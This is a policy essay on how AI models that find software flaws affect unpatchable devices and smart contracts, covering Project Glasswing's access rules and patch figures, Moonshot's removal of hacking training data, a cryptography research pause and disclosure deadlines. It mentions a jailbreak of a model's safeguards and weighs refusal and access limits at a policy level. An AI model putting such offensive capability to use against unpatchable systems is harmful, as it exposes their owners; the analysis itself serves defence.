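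The government acted on a report from Amazon engineers, who had found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the finding was narrow and did not justify recalling a product. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter for people who work on vulnerability disclosure, complained that the government had published no technical threshold and offered no visible way to appeal.

Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Mythos 5 returned more slowly. According to 9to5Mac, the government had approved a set of US organisations on 26 June, and only they had access while Anthropic negotiated for its other partners in the US and abroad.

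A 19-day interruption in access to a model does little harm to a company that repairs its own software, because the fixes it has already made stay in place. Owners of unpatchable equipment are more exposed if they use a model to watch the network around it, since that protection stops when the model does. Foreign owners have the most reason to worry, because a government can revoke their access. For that reason, *Sovereign by necessity?*, a 2026 article on export controls and national AI capability, treats access as part of a country's cyber defences. It also argues that defensive AI mostly helps those who can get, afford and run the best systems.

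### From candidate to patch

The fullest public record of what restricted access has produced comes from Anthropic's own scanning of open-source software, alongside its partners' work. Its models identify possible flaws, which the company calls candidates. Six outside security firms try to reproduce a selection of them, judge their severity, and write reports for the maintainers. If maintainers ask, Anthropic skips this check and sends them findings directly.

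Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update of 22 May 2026 gives the first results. Coopersmith's message to a security mailing list, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026), preserves the totals for all severities on that date. The later figures are from Anthropic's 2 November 2026 update of the dashboard.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
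| Candidates checked | 1,752 | 6,376 |
| Found to be real | 1,587 (90.6%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596, in 281 projects | 5,087, in 680 projects |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

As far as Anthropic knew, maintainers had patched about 6% of the reported flaws by May and about 12% by November. The May and November samples of checked flaws differ, because the May sample contained only flaws that the model had rated high or critical. The checkers agreed with that rating for 1,094 of those 1,752 flaws, or 62%. Not all the reported flaws had been confirmed. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 directly to maintainers, and some of these may be false alarms.

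The count of patches is too low in some respects. Maintainers often fix a flaw without announcing it, and Anthropic then has to find the fix by scanning. Many reports were also recent, particularly in May, when even the first ones were still early in the usual 90-day period for a fix. In other respects, the figures overstate the results. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that "real" includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers will probably never fix. "Patched" means that the project has released a fix, which users may not have installed.

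About five months after the launch, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, audited the public record in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). He found that Anthropic's summary gave 421 patched flaws while its detailed ledger showed 202. Among flaws rated by both the model and the maintainers, the model rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Eighteen flaws already had a patch when Anthropic reported them. In November Anthropic lowered three of its totals after finding that many reported flaws duplicated others, which supports Garrity's complaint about the bookkeeping. Neither the duplicates nor the undercounting comes close to explaining the gap between 5,087 reports and 629 patches.

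The delays seem to come from the backlog of findings rather than from writing the repairs. In May Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, but several maintainers had more reports than they could handle, and some asked the company to slow down. The outside firms have a backlog too. By November they had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 had reached maintainers through them. Duplicates explain part of the difference, and Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report many of the rest.

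Most of these projects have someone who can receive a report. When a maker has closed, nobody can acknowledge a report or act on it, so each confirmed flaw will stay unfixed. A list of these flaws has some use to owners if they see it. Until then, it is mainly a secret that the finder and the checkers have to keep.

The patch count is also a poor measure of how many devices built from open-source parts have been fixed. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that runs on billions of devices. The project has corrected its code, so the flaw counts as patched, whether or not the device makers have passed the fix on.

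### How the first companies used their access

Open-source volunteers are short of time, so their patch rate could understate what a well-staffed company can do with early access. Mosk's study, the main outside test of this, compares 13 companies with access to 267 Chinese firms that Anthropic's terms exclude from all its models. The 13 companies are the launch partners and IBM, which joined in May. The comparison covers October 2025 to September 2026.

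Relative to the Chinese firms, the companies with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, an increase of about 36 per company per month. Disclosures of serious flaws rose the most. Before it had access, the average company published about 4 flaws a month that its own staff had found. Afterwards it published 32, which suggests that the model uncovered new ones. The companies also kept up with repairs. Using a stream of reports from an independent disclosure programme, Mosk could rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. In a comparison with large companies outside China, over a shorter period, the rise in disclosures was only about 40% and less certain.

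The effect on attacks is less clear. Attackers exploited a smaller share of the disclosed flaws than before, but only because more flaws were disclosed. The number they exploited did not change measurably, and exploitation is so rare that Mosk could have detected only a very large change. He also did not observe whether customers installed the patches. The study is therefore good evidence that early access leads large vendors to find and repair more flaws in products they still support, but systems that cannot be patched do not benefit from those repairs.

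It also found that, as a side effect, outside researchers who had specialised in the 13 companies' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other companies outside China. Mosk regards this as a benefit to the rest of the industry. It probably is when the other companies can ship a fix. If some of the extra attention goes to discontinued products, their owners will see more flaws reported but no more fixed.

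### Who was admitted

The scheme included equipment makers from the start, since Apple, Cisco and NVIDIA all sell hardware, and the June expansion added more. But Anthropic's terms exclude Chinese makers. Five firms account for about two thirds of the flaws in Mosk's Chinese group, and the top two, Tenda and TOTOLINK, make routers. Attackers use such routers, along with cheap cameras, to build large networks of infected machines. When attackers exploited a flaw in a Chinese product, the first evidence typically appeared 175 days after the flaw became public, compared with the same day for products from Glasswing's members. Slow detection may explain some of that delay, but the delay also fits devices that owners rarely update. Chinese makers can still use Chinese models, which were weaker than Mythos Preview during the study.

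Hospitals and water utilities are harder to trace. The June group included organisations from healthcare, water and power, but Anthropic published no list and said many of the newcomers were vendors, so nobody outside the company can say how many hospitals took part. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had also gained access.

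The selection criteria made it unlikely that many owners of unpatchable systems got early access. Anthropic looked for organisations whose code could cause a catastrophe if attacked successfully, and estimated that for most of them an attack could affect more than 100 million people. A town's water utility is far below that scale, though the company that supplies its control software might reach it. Choosing suppliers makes sense when they can fix a product for all their customers at once. But it leaves out products whose suppliers no longer exist, because only the owners still have an interest in them, and each owner is too small to qualify.

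None of the twelve launch partners mainly writes smart contracts. Independent contract auditors have been able to apply for the lowest tier since October, although Anthropic's description of the tiers mentions interbank transfers and not blockchains. Early access would help most with contracts that developers have not yet deployed. If a contract is already running and cannot be upgraded, its developers could do little with a finding except warn users to withdraw their funds.

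Now that individuals can apply and expect an answer in two days, admission is a smaller obstacle than it was in April. Using the model is harder than getting access to it. Ee and Kraprayoon note that a regulated hospital needs people who can supervise a new tool and fit it in without disrupting care. Mythos also costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models, according to Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*.

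Ee and Kraprayoon mostly propose public programmes. They want governments to pay engineers to work inside hospitals and utilities, and national laboratories to test new tools on replicas of control systems before anyone connects the tools to real ones. They cite a programme at ARPA-H, the US health research agency, that is spending more than $40 million on tools that find and patch flaws in hospital equipment. Such programmes would help a small hospital more than early access to a model would, but they move much more slowly than the model releases they are meant to keep up with.

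### Sharing findings with those outside

An owner without access can still benefit if someone with access passes on a warning. Glasswing's rules at first prevented this by requiring members to keep their findings confidential, a condition that Anthropic says the members had requested. Anthropic changed the rules in May 2026, after critics said they left smaller organisations exposed. Democratic Representative Josh Gottheimer wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others" who face the same threat, according to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*.

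Members may now share what they find with security teams at other companies, industry bodies, regulators, open-source maintainers, the press and the public. They must still follow responsible disclosure norms, such as giving the maker reasonable time to produce a patch and withholding details that would help an attacker. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* points out that outsiders still depend on what members decide to tell them.

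For unpatchable systems, this change was probably more important than either expansion of the membership. A vendor that finds a flaw in a component it shares with a discontinued product cannot repair that product, but it can warn the owners, which its contract prevented until May. The new rules permit such warnings but do not require them, and a member has little commercial reason to look for a defunct competitor's customers. A public body could look for them instead. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* describes a clearinghouse, announced by the White House in July, to receive AI-assisted findings, verify them and pass them on to government and infrastructure defenders. It could be well suited to findings that cannot be reported to a maker, provided that it accepts flaws nobody will ever patch and knows who owns the affected equipment.

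### A head start without a fix

Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, who support differential access, write that Glasswing and OpenAI's programme both focus on finding vulnerabilities, and that finding them faster creates openings for attackers if the people running the systems cannot respond. Hospitals and utilities, which can rarely shut down their equipment, need protections other than patches. They propose that laboratories, developers and operators jointly build AI systems to recommend such protections, and that CISA publish such guidance for every flaw it knows attackers are using.

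Supporters of giving defenders access first usually argue that extra time is useful even without a patch. Ee and Kraprayoon note that processor flaws such as Spectre and Meltdown are rare, but the affected machines can stay in service for decades, and giving defenders early notice of a workaround is much easier than improvising one once attacks have begun. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that tested Mythos Preview, likewise advised businesses to build layered defences that limit how far an intruder can move while flaws remain unpatched, according to Computing.

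Early access gives defenders enough time to isolate most equipment that cannot be patched, but not to replace it. Anthropic expected its lead to last 6 to 12 months, and the National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) likewise judged that controlled access could give defenders time but was unlikely to last. An owner can usually put a firewall in front of a controller within that period, even if it has to wait weeks for a maintenance stop. Replacement takes longer. US federal agencies have 12 to 18 months to replace their unsupported edge devices, which are easier to replace than most equipment, and a hospital that has to budget for new scanners or a plant that has to recertify a production line will need more time than that.

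The owner also has to hear about the flaw, or at least the danger, before attackers catch up. Anthropic's published figures don't show how many owners received a warning about a product that will never get a patch. The dashboard counts reports to maintainers and the patches that follow, so it doesn't count cases where an owner moved a vulnerable controller behind a firewall. Anthropic may know of such cases from its partners in power and water. Without a count of them, the claim that early access protects unpatchable systems is based on what owners could have done with the extra time.

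Early access has a clearer benefit for equipment that can still be patched, because an unsupported device needs isolating whether or not anyone has found a flaw in it. A maker that uses a strong model to search a product for flaws during its last year of support can ship a final round of repairs before its engineers move on, and those repairs last as long as the device does. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI lists an approaching end of support as a reason to admit a company early, though they could easily ask about it on an application form.

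## The case for stricter limits on unpatchable targets

Early access for defenders and open release both help mainly because they lead to repairs. If nobody can repair a product, each additional person who can find its flaws adds to the risk, and the honest ones can do little with what they learn. On this view, AI developers should set stricter limits on finding flaws in such products, however permissive they are about other work.

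### Why the usual balance fails

Suppose a product has 100 flaws, and attackers can find 10 of them by hand. A new, publicly available model lets them find 40. If the maker uses the same model to find and fix 80 flaws, attackers keep about 8 of their 40, fewer than the 10 they started with. If the product cannot be patched, they keep all 40. With these invented numbers, releasing the model leaves attackers worse off only when the maker fixes more than three quarters of the flaws.

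Repair rates can be low even where somebody maintains the code. By November, open-source maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported, as far as the company knew. That share can rise for years, but it stays at zero for a product that no longer has a maker. Ordinary software may go through a dangerous period after a strong model appears and end up safer, but an abandoned controller stays vulnerable.

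AI companies expect attacks on places where unpatchable equipment is common. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that hospitals and water treatment plants would face many threats as AI made skilled hacking cheaper, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). They said organisations had months to prepare and called for stronger defences. A hospital cannot replace its scanners in months, so supporters of limits also want AI developers to slow attackers down.

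Defenders who know about an unfixable flaw can still isolate a device or take money out of a faulty smart contract, so it would go too far to argue that such knowledge is worthless to them. A good limit would let people learn that they are exposed while making it harder to build a working exploit.

### Four kinds of limit

A developer can limit a model's use against these systems in four ways, which require different information and take effect at different times.

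| Limit | When it takes effect | What the developer has to know | Can it single out unpatchable systems? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing work on certain targets | At each request | What the code or system is | Yes, if the developer can recognise them |
| Requiring proof of ownership or authority | When a user applies or starts a project | Who the user is, and what they own or may test | Yes |
| Leaving attack material out of training | Before release | Which material teaches hacking | No |
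| Pausing a line of research | Before anyone has a result | Which research could produce attacks | Only by subject, such as cryptography |

Only refusals and ownership checks let a developer treat an abandoned pump differently from a web browser. Both require the developer to see requests or vet users, so they do little when people run the model on their own machines. Leaving material out of training still has an effect after the model is downloaded, but it makes the model less capable for all users and against all products, including those whose makers would have fixed the flaws.

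### How developers sort users and targets

The leading American developers mostly restrict who can use their models' hacking abilities. When OpenAI announced its Astra model in September, it said the model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would at first have access to its strongest cybersecurity abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A trusted tester could presumably use those abilities on either a current browser or a discontinued router.

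Anthropic's verification scheme comes closer to setting limits by target. Its top tier requires authority to test critical systems, and its ordinary approval is tied to what an organisation owns. Both rules could protect unpatchable systems, although Anthropic wrote them for other purposes.

The top tier sorts targets by how much damage an attack could do, not by whether anyone can repair them. A grid operator with modern controllers and a supplier under contract can patch many of its flaws. An infusion pump in a small clinic may never get another patch, but an attack on one clinic would not be a national emergency. To cover the pump, a developer would have to ask whether anyone can still ship a fix. This is usually easy to find out for a named product, because makers often announce when support ends.

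China's government has proposed restricting the tools themselves, in draft export controls on 23 AI technologies published in October. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of AI systems that generate malware and would restrict exports of AI tools for finding flaws, citing the danger to critical infrastructure. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access through an API, which lets customers send requests to a model on the developer's own computers. A foreign customer could therefore still ask a Chinese model about an old controller. The draft may keep the technology in China, but it does not by itself protect any particular kind of equipment.

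### Removing attack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, tried to limit hacking ability in the model itself. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, British and American government testers had found that Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, helped with exploit development and attacks without refusing. On 24 October 2026 Moonshot announced a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and said it had removed hacking material from the model's training. It planned to publish the weights by 4 November.

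Maier (2026) gives the fullest account, in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Moonshot noticed that the model became better at finding and exploiting flaws as training went on. It traced the improvement to some security material in the general data used in the middle of training, and to security exercises in the later stage, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the ordinary programming.

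It then compared the released model with a version trained without the removal. Both had to build working exploits for recently disclosed flaws in widely used software, including the Linux kernel, with standard protections switched on. The models received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. Within three attempts, the unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model 81.0%.

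The removal therefore doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but the model still succeeds about four times in five. Kimi K3 had scored 33%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Without the removal, the new training would have raised that score by more than 57 points, and the removal reduced the gain by less than 10. Maier concludes that hacking ability comes from broad training on code. If so, a developer could remove much more of it only by making the model worse at programming, which few would accept.

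The test does not show how the removal affects work on old devices, because Moonshot used well-known software and supplied the source code. An attacker studying a discontinued controller usually has only the compiled program. A model trained on less security material might lose more ability on unfamiliar firmware than on well-known software, or about the same amount. Moonshot could run the same comparison on the firmware of discontinued products to find out.

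Moonshot made the removal to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It judged K3.1 Pro to be behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. This rule depends only on how the model compares with other models, not on what it could be used to attack. Three months may be enough for a browser maker to fix the flaws the closed models found, but a pump that nobody can patch is as exposed to the later model as it was to the earlier ones, and more people can run an open-weight model.

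Baptista reports that Moonshot also argued that open models help more organisations check their own software, including older systems that receive little attention. These older systems are often the least likely to be fixed. The removal presumably also made the model less useful to the people checking them, because confirming a serious flaw takes some of the same skills as exploiting it.

### The dispute over cryptography

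Encryption is slow to replace, and many devices and blockchains depend on methods their designers chose years ago. The strongest request a government has made for AI companies to hold back research also concerns encryption.

At first the results were public. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported advances against a proposed signature scheme and a reduced version of a common cipher, neither of which affected any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quoted the next day, thought there could hardly be a better moment for AI to become good at breaking codes. The world was already moving to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers, so engineers could account for any weakness that AI exposed in the candidates before everyone adopted them. Green's argument applies to systems that engineers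 are still designing, but not to a device that shipped ten years ago with an older method.

By then Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google were also privately telling the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking agency, that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help defeat encryption. According to VandeHei's *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026), the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause. Some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work.

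Accounts of what followed differ. In a Reuters story carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), two unnamed sources said that all three companies had paused. They said Anthropic had been on hold since October and Google's research had nearly stopped in November. VandeHei writes that it is unclear whether all three paused.

On 2 December, the NSA and two other federal bodies warned the public that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The agencies said they saw no immediate and widespread threat, but in a separate notice that day the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to the encryption that keeps sensitive information safe. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that Reuters could not immediately reconcile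 the two statements. They could both be true if the danger is serious but some way off. The price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography to prove ownership, fell sharply.

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that the government had been referring to their findings. Researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses had always existed in the underlying mathematics, but were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They were also adding safeguards to prevent their internal and commercial models from "helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography".

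That safeguard requires models to refuse requests involving a type of target, and the companies applied it to the models their own staff use as well as those their customers use. However, they did not announce a pause, and they approvingly quoted an argument against slowing research.

Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer at MIT and Turing Award winner, supports care in publishing a discovery, particularly when people need time to work out what it means and protect against it (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She opposes slowing discovery itself, because people come to trust cryptography when it survives open attempts to break it, and because nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a handful of laboratories. The article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

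The NSA was meanwhile considering going further. It had shared proposals with AI companies that would require people in the industry to have security clearances for sensitive work on cryptography, give the agency a first look at significant findings, and limit commercial users' ability to search for weaknesses. Geo News reports that the agency's plans for enforcing such rules were unclear. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make these decisions. The security expert Christopher Soghoian said "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and expected the effort to fail because foreign companies would do the research anyway.

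### Theft, rediscovery and recorded messages

Officials who fear theft and critics who expect rediscovery are worried about different dangers. A pause reduces the danger of theft, since nobody can steal an attack that no one has developed. But it does not stop a foreign laboratory from finding the same weakness independently, and American defenders would then learn of it later than they could have. Goldwasser and Soghoian are persuasive about the second danger, but the first remains. Restricting access to finished work and guarding the models, as Anthropic and OpenAI say they are doing, would hinder research less than a pause and still reduce the danger of theft, provided that the security holds.

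The timing is also an argument against a long pause. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that by some estimates Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know what is wrong and have plenty of engineers, expect to finish moving their systems to post-quantum methods in the first half of 2027. A hospital or a water utility will need longer. If the estimate is right, rivals could have comparable models before most defenders have changed anything, whether or not the United States pauses.

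Slow replacement can even be a reason to look for weaknesses sooner. An attacker can store encrypted messages now and read them once the encryption method is broken. EconoTimes' *Goldwasser Urges Faster Post-Quantum Preparation as AI Advances* (2026) raises this danger for records that must stay secret for decades. Every month that people keep relying on a weak method adds to what the attacker can eventually read, whereas an undiscovered flaw in ordinary software usually does no harm until somebody finds it. A factory buying controllers for the next fifteen years also needs to know which methods to avoid.

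Equipment that can never change its cryptographic method gets no such benefit. Goldwasser recommends cryptographic agility, the ability to switch methods when one weakens, which an old device with fixed code lacks. Further research gives its owner only a stronger reason to replace it. But the same methods also protect banks, browsers and phones, which can switch and are far more numerous. Pausing research to protect old devices would leave these other systems with less warning.

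### One library in a phone and an infusion pump

A limit based on the target works only if the model or the developer can identify the target, and the code alone is often not enough for that. The same networking or encryption library may run in a phone that gets monthly updates and in an infusion pump that gets none. A model given only a library such as wolfSSL cannot determine where every copy will be used.

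Supporters of limits can answer that the rule need not apply to libraries. If a library has a maintainer, a finding can lead to a fix, and refusing the work because an unpatchable pump contains the same code would leave phones without a patch. The rule could instead apply to whole products and live systems, which are easier to identify. A complete firmware image usually contains the names of the maker and model, and a request to test a working controller concerns a particular machine at a particular site. Cryptographic methods are even easier to identify because they are named, published standards.

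This answer makes the protection much narrower, because a limit on whole products protects the pump only from flaws in code its own maker wrote, not in code the maker borrowed. A flaw found legitimately in the shared library is also a flaw in the pump, and once the fix is public, attackers know where to look in the products that never received it.

### Owners who want to test their own equipment

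Refusing all work on medical devices or industrial controllers would stop a hospital from examining its own pumps. Anyone who found Anthropic's general filters a hindrance would find such a rule much worse, because these owners have nobody else to ask once the manufacturer has closed. The natural remedy is for the AI developer to allow the work when the hospital proves that it owns the pump.

Ownership is good evidence of authority over a live system. Only the company that runs a water plant can authorise a test of that plant, and the results mostly concern that plant. Ownership is much weaker evidence for a mass-produced device. Anyone can buy a second-hand controller, prove that they own it, and take it apart, but a flaw in its code is also present in every other unit of the same model, including thousands that belong to other people.

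A developer can deal with this by asking for more proof when the requested work is riskier. An owner who cannot patch a device mainly needs to know whether it has a serious flaw, which network connections expose it, and whether to isolate or replace it. Confirming a flaw is already within Anthropic's lowest tier. A working exploit is far more useful to an attacker than to such an owner, so before helping to build one, the developer could ask for evidence such as a professional testing record and written permission from whoever runs the equipment. This would still make some legitimate work harder. For example, a utility that wants to see a real attack fail against its new firewall before trusting it would have to hire an approved tester.

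Confirming a flaw is hard to separate from exploiting it, because the most convincing way to confirm a flaw is often to use it. A small owner might have to settle for a less certain finding. That seems acceptable when the next step is to put the device behind a firewall, which is cheap and worth doing anyway, but less so when the next step is to spend a year's budget on replacements.

### Contracts with no owner

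Ownership rules are hardest to apply to smart contracts. If a contract can be upgraded, the people who control the upgrades can at least prove that they do. A contract that can't be upgraded may have no owner in any useful sense. Its developers cannot change it, and the money in it belongs to its users, who may number in the thousands and be known only by their account addresses. The developers could prove they wrote the contract and a user could prove a deposit, but neither proof gives them authority over other people's money.

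A developer could refuse work on any contract over which nobody can show authority. This simple rule would cover just the contracts that can never be repaired, but it would also stop users from checking a contract before they put money in and from learning that they should take it out. Users who withdraw in time are completely protected, so a warning is more useful to them than to most owners of old equipment.

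It makes more sense to require authority for actions than for reading code, since anyone can read the code on a public blockchain. An AI developer could therefore let its model explain contracts and check them for flaws, but not let it build a working exploit for a live contract unless someone with a recognised role vouches for the work. This could be an established auditing firm or a body chosen by the blockchain's users, much as the US government now takes part in reviewing tests of power grids. Either would be making decisions about other people's money without most of them having asked it to, and would need rules for what to do when an audit finds a flaw that only a thief could act on quickly.

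## What to publish when no patch is coming

Anyone who uses a model to find a flaw in a live smart contract or an old pump has to decide whom to tell, whatever limits applied to the model. Most professional finders use coordinated disclosure. Its published rules mostly set how long the maker has to write a patch, so they work poorly when nobody is going to write one.

### Why finders set deadlines

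After the finder reports the flaw privately, both sides keep it secret until the maker releases a patch, an arrangement called an embargo. The finder then publishes the technical details. If the finder cannot reach the maker, or the flaw affects dozens of makers, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University can take over the correspondence.

Finders announce a date on which they will publish whether or not a patch is ready, because an embargo with no end would relieve a slow maker of the pressure of publicity. CERT/CC normally allows 45 days but may allow longer, for example when a fix requires a change to a standard. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used products, adopted a "90+30" rule in 2021. A maker had 90 days to produce a patch, and if it met that deadline, users had 30 more days to install the patch before Project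 Zero published the details.

There is some evidence that deadlines work. Project Zero (2019) reported that one software vendor's response time had improved by 40% over seven years, and that another had doubled the regularity of its security updates. The team picked both examples, and the vendors may have had other reasons to improve. But the team had extended its deadline in only 10 of 2,103 cases, so vendors had good reason to believe it would publish.

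A deadline puts pressure only on the firm that receives the report. In July 2025 Tim Willis of Project Zero pointed out that a fix often stalls at the companies that build devices around that firm's product. Project Zero began announcing, within about a week of each report, the vendor, the product, and the date the deadline would expire. The notice contained no technical details, but device makers could use it to anticipate a fix and ask for it.

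Industrial equipment can have a worse version of the same problem. JFrog's *14 flaws in NicheStack put critical infrastructure at risk* describes flaws in a networking component from the 1990s that many industrial controllers contain. Disclosure took nearly a year, partly because HCC Embedded, which had bought the component in 2016, needed time to learn how to handle the report. HCC then supplied patches on request, so device makers had to know to ask for them. In one researcher's example, installing a patch could mean flying an engineer to an offshore platform by helicopter.

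### Anthropic's new deadlines

On 16 November 2026 Anthropic announced much shorter disclosure deadlines for makers, which apply to flaws it reports from the start of 2027. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that the old rules were based on the assumptions that people would write the fixes and that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw soon. Models can now help with the fixes, and the company says separate parties are finding the same flaw more often.

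| | Reported before 1 January 2027 | Reported from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for high and critical flaws | 90 days | 30 days |
| Deadline for other flaws | 90 days | 45 days |
| Deadline for flaws under attack | 7 days | 7 days |
| Wait before bringing in an outside coordinator if the maker is silent | 30 days | 15 days |
| Wait between a patch and full technical details | 45 days | 30 days |

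Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* lets a maker that is making progress ask for 14 more days, or 7 if attackers are already using the flaw. If they disagree about severity, Anthropic generally accepts the maker's rating, which can move a flaw from the 30-day deadline to the 45-day one. Anthropic also gave maintainers another 30 days for serious unpublished flaws that were already past the old deadline.

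Anthropic makes an exception for flaws that nobody can fix quickly. It names flaws that require a change to a standard and software that is hard to deploy, such as software in critical infrastructure. In these cases it will "work with the vendor on a remediation timeline". It may also wait longer after a patch if the patch is unusually hard to install or the product is very widely used. This is sensible for a turbine controller whose maker needs eight months to test and certify an update.

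The exception is less clear when there is no vendor to agree a timeline with. Read literally, the policy would treat a company that has closed like one that does not reply. Anthropic would pass the flaw to an outside coordinator after 15 days and publish it at the deadline. The owner of a pump with a slow maker might get eight months of secrecy, while the owner of a similar pump whose maker had closed would get 30 days. The second owner also has fewer ways to respond. Anthropic can avoid this result because it reserves the right to change deadlines in extenuating circumstances or for compelling security reasons, but the policy does not say who would ask for more time on the owners' behalf.

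The policy has two further gaps. It covers closed-source products only where Anthropic has authorisation to study them, and it is hard to see who could authorise work on a product whose maker no longer exists. Anthropic also commits to sharing "details" at the deadline and "full technical details" 30 days after a patch, which leaves unclear how much it would publish about a flaw that is never patched.

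### How Google and OpenAI differ

Google had changed its policy three days earlier. Under the rule in *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026), Project Zero publishes 90 days after its report, whether or not a patch exists. The period falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. Project Zero consulted the vendors it reports to most often, who warned that a sudden cut would expose users while the vendors were still speeding up their repairs. Some vendors might also give up on a deadline they could not meet.

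Google and Anthropic disagree about whether to delay publishing a flaw's details once a patch is out. Google has dropped its extra 30-day delay because AI lets attackers work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, and the delay gave users a false sense of secrecy. Anthropic still waits, to give users time to install the fix. A device whose maker is gone never receives the fix. The choice makes little difference to its owner, because capable attackers can already work from the patch and publishing the details after 30 days helps only the less capable ones.

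Google also ignores severity because, it argues, a serious flaw is no easier for an attacker to find than a minor one. It has made rare exceptions for hardware flaws, including Spectre and Meltdown in processors, and will continue to make them. In other cases, it urges makers to plan protections besides patches, since an attacker may find the flaw first. An abandoned router has no maker to do that planning, and nothing in the policy suggests it would qualify for an exception.

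OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no deadlines. OpenAI keeps reports private by default and usually publishes only with the vendor's consent. One exception covers defunct vendors, because it lets OpenAI publish if notifying the vendor would be futile because nobody can be reached. OpenAI may also tell a limited group, such as CISA or national response teams, instead of the vendor. OpenAI introduced the policy in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), where it said it expected coordinated disclosure to become necessary as AI systems grew more capable. Anthropic and Google cite the same growth as a reason for strict deadlines.

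OpenAI's approach suits unpatchable equipment better because it lets the company choose whom to tell and doesn't force publication by a deadline meant to speed up a patch. But it also leaves owners not knowing when, or whether, they will be told about a vulnerability. A policy for these products could set a fixed date for warning owners but none for releasing the technical details.

### Publishing the details

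If a flaw will never be patched, whoever finds it can publish everything, publish only a warning with advice on protection, tell the systems' owners privately, prove that the flaw exists without revealing it, or say nothing. Real cases seldom fit just one of these options.

A good example is AMNESIA:33, a set of 33 flaws that researchers at the security company Forescout published in December 2020. The flaws were in four open-source programs that let small devices communicate over a network. In *AMNESIA:33*, dos Santos, Dashevskyi and colleagues estimated that millions of devices from more than 150 vendors had at least one of them. Much of the code was close to two decades old, one of the programs was no longer developed as a separate project, and many of the devices had probably outlived their makers' support.

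The researchers published a description of each flaw, the part of the program it was in, and its severity. They withheld the list of vendors they knew or suspected were affected, apart from a few examples. They gave the list to CERT/CC and to government agencies in the United States, Germany and Japan, and relied on those agencies and the vendors to issue their own warnings.

This arrangement protected vendors from premature accusations and made attackers do some work to find out which products to attack. But many owners were left knowing that some small devices had a dangerous flaw without knowing whether theirs did. An owner whose vendor issued no warning had to find out what the device contained, and device makers often do not document such components. Dos Santos and colleagues recommended software that identifies devices on a network, monitors their traffic and isolates the vulnerable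 ones. This advice is reasonable, though Forescout sells such software.

Even when there is no patch, makers of firewalls and monitoring tools need full details to recognise an attack, and another engineer may need them to write an unofficial repair. These people number in the hundreds, so a finder could send them the details without publishing them. The case for full publication is strongest when attackers already know about the flaw, because secrecy then mostly hurts defenders.

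### A warning without the details

A finder can instead name the product, say how serious the flaw is, and tell owners what to do. But owners then have to trust a claim nobody can check, as patients with heart implants found in 2016.

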